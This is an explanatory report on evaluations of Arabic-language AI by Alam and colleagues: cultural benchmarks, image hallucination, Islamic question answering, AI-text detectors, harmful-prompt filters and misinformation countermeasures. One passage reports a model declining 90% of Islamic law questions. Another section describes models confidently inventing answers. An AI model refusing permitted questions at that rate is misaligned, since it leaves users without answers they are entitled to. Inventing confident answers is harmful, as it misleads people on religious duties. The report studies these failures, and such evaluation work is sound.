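Models can eliminate bad options or guess in a multiple-choice test. In *Beyond MCQ*, Bhatti and Alam (2025) set out to measure how much this inflates their scores. They took 2,000 test questions about Arab culture, written in MSA, and used GPT-4.1 to turn them into open questions and to translate both versions into English and four dialects. The table gives the MSA results for models without further training. The score for open questions is BERTScore F1, which measures how similar an answer is to the reference answer.

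| Model | Multiple choice, % correct | Open questions, similarity |
|---|---|---|
| NileChat-3B (Arabic-centred) | 67.6 | 0.48 |
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic-centred) | 67.3 | 0.49 |
| Fanar-1-9B (Arabic-centred) | 65.8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (multilingual) | 62.0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (multilingual) | 79.6 | 0.57 |

The Arabic-centred models beat Qwen on multiple choice but fell behind it on open questions. Bhatti and Alam conclude that these models struggle to produce culturally grounded answers. They may well be right, but a similarity score is a poor way to show it, because a short correct answer can differ a lot from a long reference answer. When they trained ALLaM to reason before answering, its average rating from GPT-4.1, which acted as a judge, rose from 5.87 to 6.01 out of 10, while its similarity score fell from 0.72 to 0.67. They did not report judge ratings for the other models, so style could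 partly explain why the Arabic-centred models fell behind Qwen on open questions.

The dialect results also need caution, because GPT-4.1 wrote the dialect versions of the multiple-choice questions and then scored higher on them than on the MSA originals. The smaller models usually lost only two to four points when the questions moved from MSA to a dialect, far less than the gap Nawar found. Machine-written dialect is probably easier for a model, and Nawar's Iraqi questions may also require more local knowledge. Native speakers have since corrected the multiple-choice translations, but the published scores come from the uncorrected ones.

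### Right once, then wrong

Accuracy can also overstate how well models interpret images. A model might correctly accept the statement that a photograph shows a khanjar, a traditional curved dagger, and then also accept the false statement that the same object is a hunting knife. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) introduces M2CQA, a dataset that tests for this error. It has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. The team removed questions that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could both answer without the image.

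Their main measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate, is the share of images for which a model accepts at least one false statement, counting only images for which it got the true statement right:

rate = (share with the true statement right − share with all three right) ÷ share with the true statement right

Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 images and also rejects both false ones for 63 of those. Its rate is (90 − 63) ÷ 90 = 0.30. A very cautious model might accept the true statement for only 50 images and also reject both false ones for 45 of those. Its rate is 0.10, which looks better, but it judged all three statements correctly for only 45 images, compared with 63 for the first model. Mousi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rate alone.

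The table shows the rate when models simply answered "true" or "false". The last column, calculated from the published figures, is approximate.

| Model | Rate, English | Rate, MSA | Rate, dialects | True statement right, dialects | All three right, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
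| AIN | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

AIN, an Arabic-focused model, has the highest accuracy on true statements in dialects but by far the worst rate, because it labels most statements true. Fanar-Oryx, the vision model of QCRI's own Fanar project, has the lowest rate in dialects but labels many true statements false. Every model did better in English. The dialects were Egyptian and Levantine. The statements were machine translations, so awkward wording may account for some of the difference.

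The order of answer and explanation also mattered. Fanar-Oryx's rate in dialects was 0.11 when it answered before giving evidence and 0.39 when it reasoned first. Mousi and colleagues suggest that reasoning first can lead a model to change the question. In one example, Qwen identified star anise in a dish but rejected a true statement about it, on the grounds that the spice isn't common in Middle Eastern cooking. Mousi and colleagues call the harm consistent, but reasoning first lowered Gemma's rate in English, MSA and dialects. This means that propaganda detectors may be less accurate when they give reasons first, as in Afroz and colleagues' work.

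### Inventing an answer or declining to give one

A model that can't answer a question correctly may decline or make something up, and the difference matters a great deal for questions about religious duties. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short reference answer. An LLM judge marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

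The three labels separate models that a single accuracy score would treat as equal. Two models might each answer 40% of questions correctly, but one gets the remaining 60% wrong while the second gets 10% wrong and declines the rest. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) describes a similar contrast in an earlier test of Islamic law questions. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly but also gave confident wrong answers more often, while Gemini got only 1% wrong but declined 90% of the questions, which is safe but not very useful.

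On IslamicFaithQA, Fanar-2-27B answered about 48% of questions correctly, ALLaM-7B 38% and most of the multilingual models less than 30%. Those were open models of modest size, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave models access to the Qur'an in two ways. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds the five most similar verses and adds them to the prompt. In the "agentic" version, the model decides what to search for, reads particular verses and searches again if necessary. Asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, a small Qwen model with ordinary RAG confused dawn with sunrise. The agentic version correctly answered "true dawn" and cited a verse.

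The same Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 21.9% originally, 30.8% after extra training, 38.9% with RAG and 48.9% with agentic RAG. The last score is about as good as Fanar-2-27B's without retrieval, so access to sources can make up for a model being much smaller. Fanar-2-27B rose to 57.3%. The agentic method took the Qwen model 3.45 seconds per question instead of 0.52. Of 36 questions where it succeeded and ordinary RAG failed, ordinary RAG had left 24 unanswered and got 12 wrong, so much of the benefit came from answering more questions.

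These scores depend on a judge that agreed with people 79% of the time, and on each question having one right answer. Islamic schools of law often differ, and even a factual question can have several good answers. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) gives the example of a question about which verse makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer is verse 2:183, but other passages could reasonably count. Bhatia and colleagues tried to use only questions with a single answer and left disputed ones for later work.

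### Building models for the job

Alam has also helped build models that address these weaknesses. For LlamaLens, he and his colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on many news and social media tasks in Arabic, English and Hindi. They wanted to combine the accuracy of specialised systems with the convenience of a single model that takes instructions.

He also co-wrote *Fanar* (2025) with many others. It is the technical report on QCRI's Arabic-centred AI platform, which includes the Fanar models tested above. The Fanar team created its own test of Arab culture by having GPT-4o draft 7,500 questions from web pages, which reviewers corrected and cut to 1,000. A later system, Fanar-Sadiq, answers questions about Islam by dividing the work among several AI agents and grounding the answers in sources, much as agentic RAG does.

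Fanar led on IslamicFaithQA, but trailed GPT-5 on Arab culture and was overcautious with images. Since QCRI built both the Fanar models and these tests, outside results deserve extra weight, and they are not especially favourable to Arabic-centred models in general. Nawar found that two such models did worse on Iraqi Arabic than a general model of similar size, and suggests that specialising in Arabic has in practice meant specialising in MSA. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* likewise reports that large commercial models outperform smaller Arabic-centred ones.

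Alam has also worked on Bangla, the main language of his native Bangladesh. In 2024, small models trained only on Bangla outperformed LLMs that received instructions but no further training. By 2026, LLMs fine-tuned on Bangla examples performed about as well as the small models. Part of that improvement came from the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that an LLM without it can match a specialised Bangla model.

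## What does he say about AI and the information ecosystem, and what does he propose?

Alam's fullest public statement on misinformation is *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* (Abouzied, Alam and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. He wrote it with Azza Abouzied of New York University Abu Dhabi, Raian Ali of HBKU and Paolo Papotti of EURECOM in France. They argue that political instability, linguistic diversity and cultural differences make the Arab world particularly vulnerable to misinformation. They want better detection software, but also fact-checkers who work together and a public more willing to challenge falsehoods.

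Their first argument is that people in the region write in several dialects, in English and French, and in mixtures of these. In Tunisian Arabic, *ynajjim* means "he can", but in Egyptian Arabic almost the same word means "he is practising astrology", and people use it to mock someone who makes things up. A system trained on Egyptian posts could mistake a plain Tunisian statement for an accusation.

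Posts also differ in context, such as news or social media, and in format, such as text, memes or video. Five dialects, three contexts and four formats would make 60 combinations. A dataset of 6,000 examples, spread evenly, would have 100 for each combination, and a rare propaganda technique might be missing from most combinations. Abouzied and colleagues conclude that there is too little labelled data to train robust detectors. Models can apply some of what they learn in one dialect to another, so a detector doesn't need a full dataset for every combination. But performance can still fall a long way, as the results for Moroccan speech and Iraqi Arabic show.

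Labelling more data is slow because annotators need to know both the dialect and the local norms. A photograph of women in revealing clothes, for example, may offend people in some Arab cultures. Abouzied and colleagues therefore want researchers to work more closely with Arab fact-checking organisations such as Misbar and Fatabyyano. The fact-checkers' verdicts could become training data, and the resulting systems could help them find more claims worth checking.

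### How disinformers exploit a data void

A data void is a search query for which little credible content exists. Most are harmless, since a random string of letters also leads to one. The danger comes when someone fills a void deliberately, as in this invented example of a warehouse fire at a port:

1. A group that wants to blame a neighbouring country makes up the phrase "Marsa gas". It publishes pages about the gas in Arabic, English and Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters.
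2. The group spreads the phrase on social media, and worried residents search for it.
3. No credible page contains the phrase, so the group's pages fill the top results.
4. Residents trust these pages more because they found them for themselves.
5. The next day, the port authority publishes an accurate account of a "warehouse fire" in formal Arabic. People who search for "Marsa gas" still don't see it.

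Abouzied and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Golebiewski and boyd, who thought the problem was largely intractable unless search and media platforms deliberately managed it. Platforms have since moved away from such management. Meta, for instance, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme. Abouzied and colleagues therefore consider what other organisations could do on their own.

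Its evidence comes from Mannino and colleagues (2024), who built a tool that tracks the search rankings of misleading and corrective pages for chosen terms. Language models label which side each page supports. They tried the tool on past and current cases. They then used a simplified model of the web to simulate two sides with different resources competing to push their own pages up the search results.

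The side correcting the disinformation needed to publish promptly and choose carefully where to place its content. A network of influential sites was central to doing this at a reasonable cost. Abouzied and colleagues therefore recommend that fact-checkers and other credible sources, in several languages, form a coalition and link to one another. In the port example, members would quickly publish pages containing the words "Marsa gas" and link to the best account.

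They believe this could work even if platforms stopped managing disinformation altogether. That seems too confident, because search engines would still decide the rankings and might treat coordinated linking as manipulation. Disinformers can link their sites together too. And although people are likely to see a highly ranked page, they may not believe it.

### Contests to detect AI-written text

In the article, Abouzied and colleagues discuss language models mainly as tools for detecting and tracking misinformation. They write little about disinformation produced by AI, but Alam has worked on that subject elsewhere. With Maram Hasanain, he offered to mentor students on HBKU's *Towards the Robustness of Generative AI*, a project to identify AI-generated disinformation and persuasion techniques in Arabic and English. He is also the first of ten editors listed for the *Proceedings of the 1st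 Workshop on GenAI Content Detection (GenAIDetect)* (2025). The workshop, held in Abu Dhabi in January 2025, covered text, images, audio and video.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025), one of several contests at the workshop, attracted 36 teams for English text and 26 for multilingual text. In a second contest, which Alam helped organise, systems had to distinguish students' essays from AI-written ones in English and Arabic. The best systems scored above 0.98 F1. Gharib and Elgendy (2025), in *RA at GenAI Detection Task 2*, reported 0.969 in English and 0.957 in Arabic, but argued that such benchmarks do not reflect real-world use.

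Alam also co-wrote the report on the third contest, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors think detection matters because people struggle to recognise generated text and often find it more persuasive than human writing. They see detection as a defence against misinformation, phishing and other fraud.

The contest used RAID, a collection of over 10 million English documents. It pairs human texts of eight kinds, including news, poems and recipes, with versions written by 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The best system found 99.4% of the machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. The organisers also disguised texts in 11 ways, such as paraphrasing them or replacing letters with lookalikes. The best systems still found 97.7%.

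These systems had trained on text from the same models and of the same kinds as the text in the test. One team entered detectors that had not trained on RAID, and the better one found only 57.1% of the machine-written text. The organisers also set a separate threshold for each kind of text, which would be harder to do on a platform that mixes different kinds of posts.

Dugan and colleagues also found some accidental clues in the data. Only the AI-written recipes had numbered steps, for example. When the organisers removed the most obvious clues, the score of one detector they had trained fell slightly, from 92.7% to 89.7%, but they say they can't yet tell whether such clues account for the high scores.

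### Why most flags could be wrong

As with hateful memes, even a detector that performed this well outside the contest could raise mostly false alarms if AI-written posts were rare. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 posts. The detector would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 human posts, which is 495. Only 99 of its 594 flags, or one in six, would be right. The table shows how much the proportion of correct flags depends on the share of posts that AI wrote.

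| AI-written posts in 10,000 | AI-written posts caught | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 250 | 95% |

If only 1% of posts were AI-written, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1% for half its flags to be right.

Having people review the flags would not solve this if they could see only the text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people generally do no reliably better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human work. Reviewers could more usefully check whether a flagged post is false or harmful, which matters more to a platform than who wrote it.

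Independent tests in Arabic give further reason for caution. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2025) built *ALHD*, a collection of over 400,000 human-written and AI-written texts from news, social media and reviews. Fine-tuned detectors often exceeded 90% accuracy, but they did poorly on genres they had not been trained on, especially news. This is a serious weakness for detecting disinformation, since a lot of it imitates news.

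Light editing by an LLM can also mislead a detector. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) took 400 human-written articles from 2020 or earlier and asked ten LLMs to polish them without changing their meaning. They tested commercial detectors on 100 of the articles. The best, Originality.AI, classified 92% of the originals as human, but only 12% after Mistral lightly polished them.

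The researchers had asked for 10% polishing, but their similarity scores suggest that Mistral changed about a fifth of the words. Llama 4 changed about as many, yet Originality.AI classified 71% of its versions as human, so the result depends a lot on which model a writer uses. Whether the flags are mistakes depends on what the detector is used for, because a polished article does contain some AI-written wording. But a journalist who used Mistral to tidy up an honest report could easily have it classified as AI-written.

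### How much disinformation does AI write?

In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran two AI-text detectors on social media posts in many languages that matched claims professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as AI-written only if one detector rated it certain to be so and the other rated it at least possible. By this measure, AI wrote 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from early 2024.

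Macko and colleagues trust these figures because at least 93% of the method's flags were right in tests on labelled data. But AI had written between half and nine tenths of the texts in that data, so the flags would be right less often on real posts. On labelled social media posts, the method wrongly flagged about 1% of human texts. It flagged a similar share of posts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so most of those flags could be false alarms.

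The increase after 2021 is better evidence that people were using AI. The method also missed about half of the AI-written social media posts in the labelled data. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a rough estimate of 2.5% for the AI-written share in early 2024. At that share, about one in three texts flagged by a detector as good as the RAID winner would be AI-written. The share may well have grown since.

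Macko and colleagues also examined Facebook posts about the war in Gaza. They flagged over 10% of the French posts but under 0.5% of the Arabic ones. The Arabic figure is probably too low, because one detector raised so many false alarms in Arabic that the researchers disregarded its high-confidence flags.

AI authorship is also a poor guide to whether something is false. In a collection of English news articles about US elections, the method flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as AI-written. A platform that removed everything a detector flagged would remove a lot of accurate content.

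### Blocking harmful requests

Another approach is to identify a harmful request before a model answers it. This was half of ArGuard, a 2026 contest in which 35 teams took part. The other half used the Arabic memes from AHA-Memes. Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUARD SHARED TASK*, report these macro-F1 scores:

| Material | What systems had to decide | Organisers' baseline | Best system |
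|---|---|---|---|
| Memes | Hateful or not | 0.678 | 0.823 |
| Memes | Which of ten labels apply, such as mocking, dehumanisation or sarcasm | 0.295 | 0.419 |
| Prompts | Safe or unsafe | 0.592 | 0.984 |
| Prompts | Which of seven kinds of harm | 0.687 | 0.790 |

A good filter has to identify the user's intent, because sensitive words also appear in harmless questions. One unsafe prompt is a request for ways to send a colleague threatening messages anonymously, while a safe one is a question about whether a stranger's touch on a crowded bus counts as harassment. Blocking both would deny an answer to someone who may need help.

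The 0.984 for unsafe prompts probably overstates how well a filter would handle new material. About three quarters of the test prompts came from AraSafe, a collection that the organisers had left out of the training data, but one of the two joint winners added safe prompts from AraSafe to its own training. The low score for meme labels is also a little misleading, because the label "exclusion" counted for a tenth of the score but applied to only three of the 500 test memes.

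The contest also doesn't measure how well systems catch requests to write disinformation, because the organisers had to combine two collections with different labels and put misinformation in the same category as fraud and privacy violations. They also moved "illegal activities" to "bullying". Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some of these matches were inexact and caused a few errors. They recommend human oversight of automatic moderation because such systems can miss harmful content and flag harmless content.

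### Getting people to speak up

Abouzied and colleagues also want to encourage what they call social correction, in which ordinary users challenge misinformation. Users might reply to a false post, flag it or contribute to Community Notes, a crowdsourced fact-checking system. People who know the dialect and the local context may notice misinformation that an outsider or a detector would miss.

But people often keep quiet because they worry that a correction will damage a relationship, embarrass the other person, achieve nothing or break a social norm. The article cites research by Gurgun, Noman and colleagues that compared people in Arab countries and the UK. Both groups overestimated how much speaking up would harm relationships and how futile it would be.

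If those fears are exaggerated, telling people so might help. Campaigns against smoking and drinking have used this "social norms" approach to correct people's beliefs about what others do or think. Someone who hesitates to question an uncle's post about a miracle cure might speak up after learning that most people don't mind a polite correction. Platforms could also add stickers reading "Is this source credible?", which can encourage more corrections than an ordinary comment box. Abouzied and colleagues suggest presenting correction as a service to the community, since Arab culture values altruism and group benefit.

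The evidence that people misjudge the risks is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. Abouzied and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which prompts work best and how to turn users' wishes into effective designs. They also propose that governments pay for social media campaigns at critical moments. This is hard to reconcile with their own observations that many people distrust formal media and that some disinformers have state backing, so a correction from a relative may be more persuasive than a government advertisement.

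### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Their longer-term proposal is inoculation, or prebunking, in which people practise resisting a weak version of a misleading argument to prepare for stronger ones. Alam has helped build a prebunking app, CritiSense (2026). Its study of 93 users measured satisfaction and ease of use, but these results don't show that users became better at resisting misinformation.

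Other researchers have tested this more directly. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026) describes a study that tested 196 people before and after they played either *Bad News*, a game about the techniques of misinformation, or Tetris. The *Bad News* players improved more at spotting the techniques. A similar trial of CritiSense could also measure whether the effect lasts and whether people share less misinformation.

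It would need to include honest posts too. The same review lists a study in which 47 primary school pupils became more sceptical of online information after playing a game, but that is an improvement only if they still believe reliable sources.
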